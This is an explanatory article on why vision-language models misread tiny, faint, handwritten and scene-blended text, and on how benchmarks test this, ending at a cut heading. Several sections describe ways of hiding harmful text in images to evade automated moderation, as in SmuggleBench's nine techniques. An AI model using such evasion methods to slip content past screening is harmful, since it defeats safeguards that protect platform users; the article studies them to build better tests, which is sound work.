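# How vision-language models fail on small, faint and handwritten text, and the safety errors that follow

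## How a vision-language model reads text in an image

A vision-language model (VLM), which some researchers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's recent GPT models are all VLMs. So are open models such as Alibaba's Qwen series, whose inner workings outsiders can examine. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and, very often, read text. The ability to read emerges from training on web-scale data, as *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) notes, without anyone programming rules for it.

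Vision-language models read clean print well. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, a score of 96.1 out of 100 on DocVQA, a standard set of questions about scanned documents. Google tells developers that standard documents are rarely read better above its medium image setting. Models do worse when letters are tiny, pale, handwritten or worked into a scene. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 pairs of images. Both images in a pair held the same words in the same place, but one showed them plainly and the other altered them, for instance by mirroring them, drawing them in dots or blending them into a generated scene. The model answered correctly on 99.4% of the plain images and 25.8% of the altered ones.

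Such errors become a safety problem when another decision depends on the reading. In a study of post screening, *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined traffic from a working moderation system and found web addresses, contact details and slogans that people could read but that the reviewing model reported as no text. A tool that removes private data can black out only the names and addresses it has read, so an envelope it misses in the background of a photo stays legible. With documents such as prescriptions, the worst outcome is a plausible wrong digit. If the model instead reports that it cannot read the dose (abstention), this at least prompts someone to check the original document.

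### From upload to answer

Suppose a user uploads a 4000 by 3000 pixel phone photograph of a kitchen table and asks for all the text in it. The photograph shows a medicine box, a faded till receipt and a handwritten note on the table.

The service may shrink the photograph before the model receives it. Size limits vary, and some services leave a photo of this size unchanged. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) calculated that newer Claude models receive it at 2212 by 1659 pixels, which reduces every length to about 55% of the original. The capitals in the brand name on the medicine box shrink from 100 pixels high to 55 and remain easy to read. Those in the batch number shrink from 8 pixels to a little over 4, which is close to the limit for reading. Even on the smallest images in their test, the models that Vohra and Xu examined needed capitals roughly 4 to 6 pixels high to read half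 of a set of printed codes.

Small letters are lost at this step, and rewording the question cannot recover them. The user can't see the loss because the full photograph is still on the screen. Anthropic's *Vision*, its guide to sending images, warns developers that resizing can make text less legible, and OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends that they use the original level of detail for handwriting and tiny labels.

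Shrinking an image also makes faint strokes fainter, because it averages neighboring pixels. Suppose a stroke on the receipt is one pixel wide with a brightness of 200, on paper with a brightness of 220, where black is 0 and white is 255. Halving the image's width and height averages the stroke with an equally wide strip of paper. The resulting pixels have a brightness of 210, so the difference from the paper falls from 20 to 10.

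Next the model cuts the image into small squares. Anthropic says Claude's squares are 28 by 28 pixels, and OpenAI says many of its models use squares of 32 by 32. Each square becomes an image token, a unit of the model's input. The reduced kitchen photograph makes a grid of 79 by 60 squares, or 4,740 tokens. A whole line of the batch number may fit inside two or three of them.

The vision encoder turns pixels into numerical features. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes the steps in Qwen3.8, an open model. The encoder first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list with information from the other patches, so the encoder can combine a letter's curve in one patch with its stem in the next. Finally, it merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token. Each token represents the 3,072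 colour values of a 32 by 32 pixel region with 2,048 numbers.

To measure how much fine detail survives in the finished tokens, the AllSpark Team trained simple decoders to rebuild the original pixels from them. The decoders recovered at least half of the variation only for patterns whose repeats were about 42 pixels or more apart. In another test, the team swapped the light and dark bands in fine stripes that repeated twice per token. On a scale from 0 to 2, the features of the two versions were 1.42 apart after the encoder's first step but only 0.07 apart in the finished tokens.

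Qwen3.8 can read small print, even though these figures taken at face value imply that it can't. Vohra and Xu found that Qwen3.8-27B reads half of their codes when the capitals are 5.4 pixels high. The figures probably look worse because rebuilding pixels is harder than reading. An encoder can discard the exact pattern of light and dark and still keep a feature that means "there is a 7 here". Presumably it does this best for letter shapes that were common in its training data.

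Faint strokes may be lost at this stage, because the pale digits on the receipt differ from the paper barely more than the grain of the paper does. This is partly an inference, since the AllSpark Team tested stripes and not pale ink. The evidence is more direct for text hidden in the broad shapes of a scene. Peng and colleagues generated 500 pairs of scenes, with a hidden string in one scene of each pair, and trained simple classifiers on the features inside the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B. The features strongly indicated whether a scene held text, but only weakly indicated which character it held. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.956 and 0.981 at detecting text, but at most 0.718 at identifying which of ten Chinese characters was present and 0.612 for ten Latin letters.

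The last part is the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image's features enter the language model's context like any other token, alongside the user's question. The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied how words get from the image tokens into the answer by examining attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens feed into the next word. At each step, a small group of heads attends to the part of the image that holds the word the model is about to write. Many of these heads also copy phrases from ordinary text. Disabling the 20 heads (of 336) in Qwen2-VL-2B that did most of that text-only copying raised the error in transcribing images from 0.11 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

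They also took pairs of images that differed in a single character and swapped in the other image's content at that one spot, without changing where the model attended. This moved the output towards the other image's character nearly seven times as far as the same swap through randomly chosen attention heads did. So transcription looks like a long series of look-ups, each followed by a copy.

Each new word depends on the image, but also on the words before it and on what the model learned in training about which words tend to follow which. On a clean page, the image and these expectations agree. On the handwritten note, an unusual letter may not match any letter well, so the model writes the likely word instead, and "call Anja" comes out as "call Anna". *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors with images that contained two texts, one in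 sharp outline and one in soft shading. Sometimes a model got a few of the shaded letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones. More often it wrote a phrase unrelated to the shaded text, though the prompt had said there was a second text, which encouraged the model to invent one.

The language model sometimes fails to use information that reaches it. The AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a row that spanned ten image tokens. A simple classifier predicted the number of shapes from the tokens without error. The language model, given the same tokens, scored 0% whenever there were more shapes than tokens. The task tested counting rather than reading, but it suggests that the encoder may not be responsible for every failure.

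### The older way of reading

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) splits the task between two components. The first finds regions of the page that look like text and draws a box around each. The second recognises the characters in each box, often using a dictionary to correct the result. Errors in this process tend to be visible, such as a line with no box or a string like "1buprofcn" that a spell-checker catches. A VLM generates sentences directly from image tokens. It produces no boxes unless the user asks for them, and its mistakes can be real words that a spell-checker accepts.

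The old distinction between finding text and recognising it is still useful for diagnosing errors. Cao and colleagues asked for a box along with each answer and measured how well it overlapped the true one, with 100% for a perfect fit. Mirror writing cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 99% to 2% but left the overlap at 92%, so the model was finding words it could not read. With text blended into a generated scene, accuracy fell from 99% to 24% and the overlap from 92% to 41%, so in that case the model often failed to find the words.

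### Four kinds of difficult text

Microtext is text whose letters are near the smallest size the model can resolve, such as the ingredients on a chocolate bar in a photo of the whole shop shelf. The useful measure is cap height, the height of a capital letter in pixels. Cao and colleagues instead define tiny text by the share of the image it fills. By that definition, a line in a very large photo can count as tiny even if its capitals are 40 pixels high.

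Low-contrast text has a colour or brightness close to that of its background. The faded receipt is an example.

A computer font in a handwritten style is a poor substitute for real handwriting, because every "e" in it looks the same. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had two models transcribe text in one of these fonts, and the models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong.

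In blended text, the large-scale light and dark areas of a scene form the letters. A football crowd holding up coloured cards can spell out a club's name in a similar way, readable from across the pitch but not from a few rows away. Readers recover such text by squinting or stepping back, which is why Peng and colleagues call it "squint text". These kinds of text can also overlap, as when a pencilled note in the margin of a photographed page is small, faint and handwritten.

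### Scoring a transcription

The simplest test of reading is transcription. The tester asks the model to write out all the text in an image and compares the result with a human transcription. Under exact-match scoring, the model gets a point only if the two are identical, usually after the tester standardizes capitalization and spacing. This method suits short codes, where one wrong character makes the code useless.

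For longer text many studies use ANLS, short for average normalised Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance $d$ between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives an error between 0 and 1, and the usual form of the score for one text is

$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

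with $s$ set to 0 if the error is one half or more. ANLS is the average of $s$ over all the texts, here multiplied by 100.

Suppose a prescription reads "take 5 mg daily" and the model writes "take 50 mg daily". The two strings differ by one inserted character, and the longer one has 16 characters, so the ANLS score is 93.75 out of 100, while exact match gives zero. The patient would get ten times the prescribed dose. ANLS is a good measure of how much of a text a model recovers, but it is a poor guide to whether the errors are dangerous.

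Large gaps in ANLS do mean something. On the 1,076 moderation images that Peng and colleagues collected, people scored 98.6 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.5, while the same model reached 95.93 on DocVQA. (DocVQA asks questions instead of requesting a full transcription, so the last comparison is a rough one.)

### Scoring a screening decision

A model that screens posts makes a yes-or-no decision about each image, and that calls for other measures. Imagine 100 images, 20 of them harmful:

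| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful images that the model does not flag, 4 of 20, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the model flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, 16 of 24, or 67%, and it would be lower if harmful images were rarer. These four measures do not distinguish a harmful image that the model could not read from one that it read correctly and judged to be safe.

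## Choosing test images that people can read

Failing to read text counts as a model error only if people can read that text. Testers therefore need to show each image to people first and establish what the text says. They also need harmless images for comparison, and text that gets harder to read in known steps. Recent benchmarks meet these needs in quite different ways, which affects what their scores mean.

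### The human check

*Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) introduced SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images that use nine techniques to get harmful content past automatic screening. Six of the techniques make the text hard to read. The set includes 200 images each of tiny, partly covered, low-contrast, handwritten and distorted text, and 400 with text blended into an AI-generated scene. The other 300 images keep the text legible but disguise its meaning, for instance by surrounding it with many irrelevant words. Three annotators checked each image independently, and the team kept it only if at least two agreed on an unambiguous reading.

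That is a fairly lenient rule. Suppose each annotator has the same chance $p$ of reading a given image, independently of the others. The image passes with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

so an image that half of all people can read gets in half the time. If all three annotators have to succeed, the probability is $p^3$ and the same image gets in only 12.5% of the time. Strictness has a cost, though. An image that 90% of people can read passes the lenient rule 97% of the time and the strict one 73% of the time. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, chose the strict rule for their test of everyday visual tasks, and gave reviewers 60 seconds per question.

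SmuggleBench's low-contrast images seem to conflict with its rule that two out of three people must have read the text. In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe the finished images as containing "imperceptible embedded text". They may have used the word loosely, or the annotators may have known what to look for. Without published reading scores for those 200 images, a model's failure on them is weaker evidence than its failure on the handwritten ones.

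People do not always recognise the targets in test images better than models do. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole, people recognised 82.86% of the targets in one family of images, against 8.38% for the best model. In another family, people recognised 71.43% and the best model 88.24%. Whether people can read an image also depends on which scripts they know. HC-Bench, the test set from *SemVink* (2025), includes 56 images with hidden words, and half of the words are in Chinese or other non-Latin scripts. Someone who reads only English could not transcribe those, however clear they were.

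A good human check can be small. İncidelen and colleagues recruited ten people to check their 300 images, each of which had one text in sharp outline and another in soft shading. Two people read each image. They were told to write only what they could read, not to guess, and to leave the answer blank if they could read nothing. At full size, participants read 96.3% of the shaded texts exactly right. But they also saw tiny copies of the images, in which only the shaded text is readable. Anyone who saw the tiny copy first would have known the answer, and the paper does not give the order.

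### Whether viewers know to look

Readability also depends on what the tester tells the viewer. Someone scrolling past a picture of a forest may see only trees, but may squint and find a word within seconds if told that the picture contains one.

Benchmarks differ in how much of this help they give a model. In SmuggleBench, the model is prompted to report any text it can see. The questions in AdvSpot, a set of 383 images from Cao and colleagues, are each about one region, such as the words above a certain object. The question reveals that there is text and roughly where it is, so the model has less searching to do. A wrong answer on AdvSpot is therefore better evidence that the model can't read the text. SmuggleBench is closer to the conditions of a screening system, which isn't told beforehand that an image contains text.

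Scores for people and models are comparable only if both get the same hint. Su and colleagues gave reviewers the same question that the models would later get. İncidelen and colleagues tried two prompts, a simple request to transcribe and a step-by-step explanation of where the second text was and how to attend to it. None of the six models read more than 1% of the shaded texts at full size with either prompt, so the lack of a hint does not explain the failure.

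How much help people should get when checking whether test images are readable depends on the use. Someone looking for a home address in the background of a photo will zoom in and take their time, so a tool that removes private data has to find any text a determined reader could. The right amount of help is less clear for post screening, because some viewers know to look for hidden text and others scroll past. Testers could ask one group to describe each picture, tell another group that it contains text, and report both results.

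Zooming can also let people see detail that the model never receives. Reviewers for HumanSightBench could zoom and pan at the original resolution, though they could not crop or enhance the image. This is a sensible way to check that the answer is in the file, but the model may get a smaller copy, as with the batch number in the kitchen photograph. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not match viewing conditions. For very small text, it is worth running the human check on both the original and the reduced copy. If people can read only the original, the resizing is at fault, and a better model behind the same size limit would probably fail too.

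### A verified transcription

Expert annotators typed out the harmful text in SmuggleBench's collected images. For the synthetic images, the text was already known from the generation prompt, and experts verified it.

AdvSpot uses transcription to check legibility. Cao and colleagues started with tens of thousands of real-world images. For each one, two annotators separately drew a box around the difficult text, transcribed it and labelled its type. The team kept only the regions on which both agreed. Two people who can't read a word will rarely write down the same wrong one, so agreement is decent evidence that the text is legible. A large Qwen model then wrote a question for each remaining region, and experts reviewed the questions twice, which left 389 questions covering 13 types of difficulty.

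A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model read the text when the word is easy to guess. One HumanSightBench image shows a comic-style speech bubble with the letters "cirto". Four leading models all answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", a likely word for such a bubble. A hurried annotator could make the same mistake, so the reference transcription has to preserve misspellings. Otherwise the test marks a guess as correct and an accurate reading as wrong.

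The boxes in AdvSpot help show whether a right answer came from the right place. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 both answered about 35% of the questions correctly. When Cao and colleagues also required the model's box to overlap the true one by at least half, GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell to 15.9% and Kimi-K3's to 23.7%. Some of that drop may have little to do with reading, since a model can find the text and still report its coordinates badly.

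### Difficulty in steps

SmuggleBench and AdvSpot sort images by type, but neither varies one type in measured steps. A low score on tiny text shows that a model has trouble with it, but not whether the model could read slightly larger letters. Scores are also more precise when there are more images. AdvSpot has 30 to 35 examples of each type, and a score of 50% on 35 examples has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With SmuggleBench's 200, the margin is about 7 points.

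*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a graded image set called FreqBlind, which hides 50 object outlines and 50 four-letter words in 20 scenes each, at three levels of visibility, for 6,000 images in all. Half of the words are invented but pronounceable, which limits how far a model can get by guessing. In the full-size images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 0.1% of the words at the faintest level, 0.7% at the middle level and 6.9% at the clearest. Shrinking the images first raised these figures to 9.1%, 68.8% and 82.9%. A tester who used only the faintest images would conclude that shrinking barely helps, while one who used only the clearest would conclude that it mostly solves the problem.

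Each level needs its own human score, because the faintest may be beyond people too.

Synthetic images are easiest to grade because the tester can hold everything but the text constant. Collected images have odd pen strokes and compression damage that are hard to imitate. SmuggleBench takes its tiny and handwritten text from online communities that try to evade moderation, but its low-contrast and blended text is synthetic. A difference between its handwriting and low-contrast scores could therefore come from the type of text, the source of the images, or both. A tester could avoid this by including both collected and synthetic images of every type of text.

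### Harmless images that look the same

A model that flags every image catches all the harmful ones, so a screening test needs harmless images too. Li and colleagues collected 1,700 safe images from the open web, the same number as the harmful ones. They do not report matching the two sets by type of text, and ordinary web images presumably contain little faint or tiny writing.

A filter that can't read but flags every image with handwriting can look excellent on a test with few harmless handwritten images. If the test has 200 harmful handwritten images and 1,700 harmless images, 20 of which contain handwriting, the filter catches every harmful handwritten image and has a false positive rate of only 1.2% (20 in 1,700). Adding 200 harmless handwritten notes, such as shopping lists and birthday cards, would reveal the problem, because the filter would flag all of them.

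Something like this may have happened when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half of their harmful and harmless images and tested it on the rest. Before training, the model judged 98.1% of the harmful tiny-text images safe. After training, it judged only 2.4% safe, yet it could transcribe the harmful text in just 44.6% of the harmful tiny-text images. The team infers that the model mostly learned what such images look like. Testing it on harmless images with tiny text would have shown directly how often it was reacting to appearance alone.

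The harmless images should also resemble the harmful ones in features such as source, image size, language and subject. When Peng and colleagues made pairs of scenes with and without hidden text, they ran the text-free scenes through the same generating process, so that a classifier could not use traces of that process to tell the two apart. Text-free images can also show whether a model invents text, since they contain no words to transcribe.

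Images with harmless words and images with the words missing test for different errors, but neither tests whether the model can read the harmful words when they are clear. To test that, the tester needs a clean copy of each difficult image, like those in the 500 pairs that Cao and colleagues used. If the model also misjudges the clean copy, legibility is not the main problem.

Software is a poor substitute for people when checking whether difficult images are readable. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, pairs harmful and benign images and uses OCR software to confirm that their text is legible. That check suits a test of refusals, but in a test of hard-to-read text it would reject many of the images that people can read and machines can't.

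### Images chosen because models fail

*VACoT* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvOCR, a benchmark that began with 1,241 images, including known failures and classic examples from the internet. The team removed the images that Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 both read correctly, which left about 200. They picked representative examples from these, added synthetic ones that followed the same patterns, and wrote 100 questions worded to draw wrong or uncertain answers from GPT-5. GPT-5 answered 17% of them correctly on a single attempt.

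That score leaves out the roughly 1,040 images that the team discarded. If both models read all of those, each read at least 84% of the starting collection, which already included many hard cases.

Choosing images this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each misread 100 of 1,000 images, with 40 images misread by both. If the test keeps only the 100 images that A misread, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, even though both score 90% on the full set.

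AdvOCR's results show signs of this. GPT-5 scored below the older GPT-4.1 (17% against 22%), and Qwen2.5-VL-72B barely beat a version with 3 billion parameters (15% against 13%). With only 100 questions, gaps this small could be due to chance. But GPT-5's weakness seems to be real, even if AdvOCR exaggerates it. Cao and colleagues ran nine models on AdvOCR, SmuggleBench and AdvSpot, and GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5, came last on all three, although the published procedures for SmuggleBench and AdvSpot include no filtering by GPT-5. Other models' rankings changed between benchmarks. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Gemini-3-Flash on AdvOCR, 38% to 30%, but lost to it on AdvSpot, 35.2% to 45.2%.

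SmuggleBench probably has a milder form of the same bias. People who post images to evade moderation are likely to reuse the ones that get through, so images collected from them will tend to be hard for the systems they were meant to evade.

A low score on a set like AdvOCR shows that a kind of failure exists, provided that people can read the images, and Xu and colleagues describe no test with readers. The set can also show whether a change to a model helps, as long as the model wasn't trained on it. It can't give the error rate on ordinary images, because that depends on how common the hard cases are. If a model misses 90% of harmful posts with difficult text and 3% of the rest, it will miss 474 of 10,000 harmful posts when 2% have difficult text, and 2,040 when 20% do. A benchmark of hard images can be used to estimate the 90% miss rate, but to find how many posts have difficult text,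 people have to read a random sample of real posts. The same limit applies to *ImpText*, a benchmark of deliberately concealed text on which the best proprietary model scored 35.79%.

### Tasks that people find easy

HumanSightBench, from November 2026, has 2,876 questions about images, of which 1,318 involve reading text. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer that the image supports, and be impossible to answer from its wording alone. Three adults who had not seen any model's predictions then had to answer it correctly. Su and colleagues discarded questions whose evidence was too small or degraded for ordinary inspection, so the set probably contains little true microtext.

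Recent models still did poorly, even though each had three attempts per question and got credit if any one was right. On the text questions, Qwen-3.8-Max came first with 62.7% and GPT-6-Astra scored 58.0%. On the 137 questions about recognising the content of a text, the best score was 45.3%. Evidently, even recent models have trouble with readable text in images that nobody designed to defeat them.

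But these percentages also come from a filtered set. After the human checks, the team removed questions that models answered too easily. They do not report which models they used, what threshold they set or how many questions they removed, so readers cannot repeat the 84% calculation for HumanSightBench. They describe the scores as diagnostic of the remaining questions, not as estimates of how often models err in everyday use. HumanSightBench has the strongest human evidence of the four sets, but AdvOCR's filtering is easier to interpret.

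| Test set | Size | Human check | Models' part in the selection | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmuggleBench, Li and colleagues | 1,700 images | Two of three annotators agree | No filtering reported | 1,700 safe web images, no matching by text type reported |
| AdvSpot, Cao and colleagues | 383 images, 389 questions | Two annotators agree | A model wrote the questions | A separate set of 500 clean and altered pairs |
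| AdvOCR, Xu and colleagues | 100 questions | None reported | Removal of images that two named models read | None reported |
| HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues | 2,876 questions | Three of three answer correctly | Removal of questions that unnamed models found easy | None reported |

### A checklist for building a test

- Have at least three people read each image without seeing the answer, and publish the share who succeed for each type of text and level of difficulty.
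- Record what the readers knew, how long they had and whether they could zoom. Give the model the same hint.
- For small text, repeat the human check on the reduced copy that the model receives.
- Get two independent transcriptions, keep misspellings, and mark where the text is.
- Vary size or contrast in steps, with enough images at each step to tell the scores apart.
- For every type of difficult text, include harmless examples from the same kinds of source, along with text-free images and clean copies of the harmful ones.
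- Choose the images before running the models under test. If a model helps to filter them, name it, report how many images it removed, and leave it out of the rankings.
- To estimate everyday error rates, add a random sample of the images that the system will actually handle.

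## Measuring the smallest text a model can read

A tester can find the smallest text a model can read by showing it text at a series of sizes and recording its accuracy at each one. Vohra and Xu did this in November 2026 with a test they call an eye exam. They tested seven models, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-27B.

### The eye exam

Each image shows one random five-character code in black on a small white label, against a plain grey background (the canvas). The characters come from a set of 22 letters and digits that excludes look-alikes such as O and 0. A thick red ring around the label stays visible however much a service shrinks the image, so the code is easy to find. A wrong answer therefore almost always means that the model could not read the code.

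Vohra and Xu used ten cap heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, on four canvas sizes: 1024 by 768, 2048 by 1536, 4096 by 3072 and 8000 by 6000 pixels. With 20 codes for each combination of height and canvas, the full exam has 800 images. A model gets credit only if it gets all five characters right, which would happen by random guessing about once in 5 million tries.

Twenty codes are too few to judge a single size precisely, because a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The team therefore fitted a logistic curve to the scores at all ten sizes:

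$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln h_{50})}}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the share of codes at cap height $h$ that the model reads without error, and $k$ sets how steeply that share rises. The readable size is $h_{50}$, the cap height at which the model reads half of the codes. Because the curve uses the logarithm of the height, the step from 4 to 8 pixels equals the step from 8 to 16.

Reading half of the codes correctly is a low standard for tasks where errors matter. If a model reads each character correctly with the same probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets half of the five-character codes right when $q^5 = 0.5$, so $q$ is about 0.87. At that text size, it would read a ten-character batch number correctly only a quarter of the time. The readable size is useful for comparing models and settings, but a system that reads prescriptions needs much larger letters.

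### How the readable size grows with the image

The table gives the readable text size in pixels of the original image, and each canvas is named by the length of its long side. Vohra and Xu tested the Claude models at their current size limit and at the lower limit of older Claude models.

| Model | Setting | 1024 | 2048 | 4096 | 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | current limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
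| Claude Haiku 5.5 | older limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | current limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | older limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
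| GPT-6 Luna | high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest canvas, every model's readable size was 6 pixels or less. On the 8000-pixel canvas, Sonnet needed capitals 12.0 pixels high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13.2 at its high setting, which matches its default. So a model can read 10-pixel capitals in a small screenshot but miss them in a very large photo.

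Sol's default setting has a range in one cell because OpenAI's models also misread some large codes there, which a logistic curve can't describe. When the team sent a tenth of the images a second time, the models gave the same code as before in 84% to 100% of cases.

### What each service does to a large image

Claude's service shrinks an image to the largest size that meets two limits, one on its long side and one on its image tokens. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for older models. The token limit determines the final size of nearly all photos, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. On older models, an A4 page at 130 dots per inch (1075 by 1520 pixels) is within the pixel limit but would need 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1307 pixels. Developers can ask the service to reject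 oversized images instead, so that they know when an image is too large.

Google's *Media resolution* lists four token limits for an image sent to Gemini 3 or 4: 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240. The default is 1,120 for an image but 560 for a PDF page, so a scanned page may lose detail if the user sends it as a PDF. Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu used their reading scores to estimate how large an image Gemini 3.8 Flash effectively keeps.

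By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at full size, but the service rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Luna and Sol behaved the same way in the eye exam. The high setting shrinks images to at most 2,500 squares, and for GPT-5.4 the default is the same as high. For GPT-5.1, the service instead fits the image into a 2048-pixel square and then reduces the short side to 768 pixels. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 came last on all three benchmarks that Cao and colleagues ran, although it would matter only for images above that size.

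The next table applies these rules to a 4000 by 3000 pixel photo that contains capitals 12 pixels high.

| Model and setting | Limit | Photo arrives at | Capitals arrive at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels, 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 6.6 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1,568 pixels, 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 | 3.8 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 280 tokens | about 1,300 pixels wide | about 3.9 pixels |
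| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 pixels wide | about 6.9 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | about 3,400 pixels wide | about 10 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | rejection above 30,000 squares | 4000 × 3000 | 12 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 2,500 squares | 1824 × 1368 | 5.5 pixels |
| GPT-5.1, default | short side of 768 pixels | 1024 × 768 | 3.1 pixels |
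| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | full size | 12 pixels |

For current Claude models, the letters are 12 × 2212 / 4000, or 6.6, pixels high after resizing. On the smallest canvas, which Claude's service does not resize, Haiku needed letters 4.7 pixels high and Sonnet needed 4.2, so both should read these letters well. At the older limit, the letters are 3.8 pixels high after resizing. Haiku needed 4.4 pixels and Sonnet needed 4.3 on the smallest canvas at that setting, so both should fail more often than not.

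The 4096-pixel canvas is almost the same size as the photo, so its results are a check on the calculation. At the current limit, the readable sizes are 8.1 pixels for Haiku and 6.5 for Sonnet, and 12-pixel letters are larger than both. At the older limit, Haiku needs 12.5 pixels, so it should read slightly under half of the codes, as the calculation predicted. But Sonnet needs only 9.9 and should read more than half, so the height of the letters Sonnet receives doesn't fully predict whether it can read them.

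### Does shrinking explain everything?

If shrinking were the only cause, letters that reach the model at the same height would be equally readable whatever canvas they came from. Multiplying the smallest readable size on each canvas by the image's scale factor gives the height at which those letters reach the model. At the current limit, this height is between 4.0 and 4.8 pixels for Haiku on all four canvases. For Sonnet it ranges from 3.3 to 4.4 pixels, a difference of about a third.

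Vohra and Xu had decided to count shrinking as a sufficient explanation if these values differed by at most 25%. Haiku passed at both limits and Luna passed at its high setting, while Sonnet and Sol narrowly failed. But many of the curves jump from few correct answers to nearly all correct between one tested size and the next, so the exact crossing point depends on the fitting method. With other reasonable fitting choices, Haiku at the current limit sometimes fails and Sol sometimes passes.

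Claude's two limits allow a more direct test. On the two largest canvases, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, so the smallest readable text should be 1.74 times as large under the older limit. Haiku came close to this on the 8000-pixel canvas, where its smallest readable text was 1.73 times as large, and so did Sonnet, at 1.78 times. But both models had a ratio of only about 1.55 on the 4096-pixel canvas. Shrinking is clearly the main reason Claude misses small print in large photos, but it doesn't explain every difference.

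Gemini failed the test because its token count is a poor measure of how much detail it receives. At the high setting, the service turns any image of these proportions into a grid of 38 by 28 tokens, whatever the image's size. Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token high on the smallest canvas and 0.06 of a token high on the largest, so each token must carry more detail when the image is large. The scores fit better if the service shrinks every large image to a fixed width, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the high setting. Shrinking may therefore be the main cause for Gemini too. But Vohra and Xu inferred that width from the same reading scores, so the fit isn't independent evidence.

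Qwen is the clearest exception. The service that hosts it keeps the three smaller canvases at full size, yet Qwen's readable size rose from 5.4 to 6.2 to 9.0 pixels across them. The number of tokens grew from 768 on the smallest canvas to 12,288 on the 4096-pixel one, which may make it harder for the model to pick out the few that hold the code. Vohra and Xu did not test this explanation.

When a model misreads an image that a service has shrunk, the lost pixels may not have caused the error. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied questions that three small open models got wrong on the whole image but right with a close-up from the original. They then gave the models a close-up enlarged from the shrunken image instead, which added no new detail. When the shrunken image had about a seventeenth of the original pixels, this fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending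 on the benchmark. Enlarging a random region of the same size fixed 1% to 3%. For the errors that the enlargement fixed, the shrunken image had enough detail to answer the question, but the models received that detail in too few tokens to use it.

Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, found a similar effect with paragraphs drawn in characters about 6 pixels high and then enlarged. Qwen3-VL-8B's transcriptions contained the key phrase for 49% of the questions when the characters were enlarged to 9 pixels and for 86% at 15 pixels, although both images held the same information. The readable size therefore depends on how much detail survives shrinking and how many tokens each letter covers.

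### Why the codes are random

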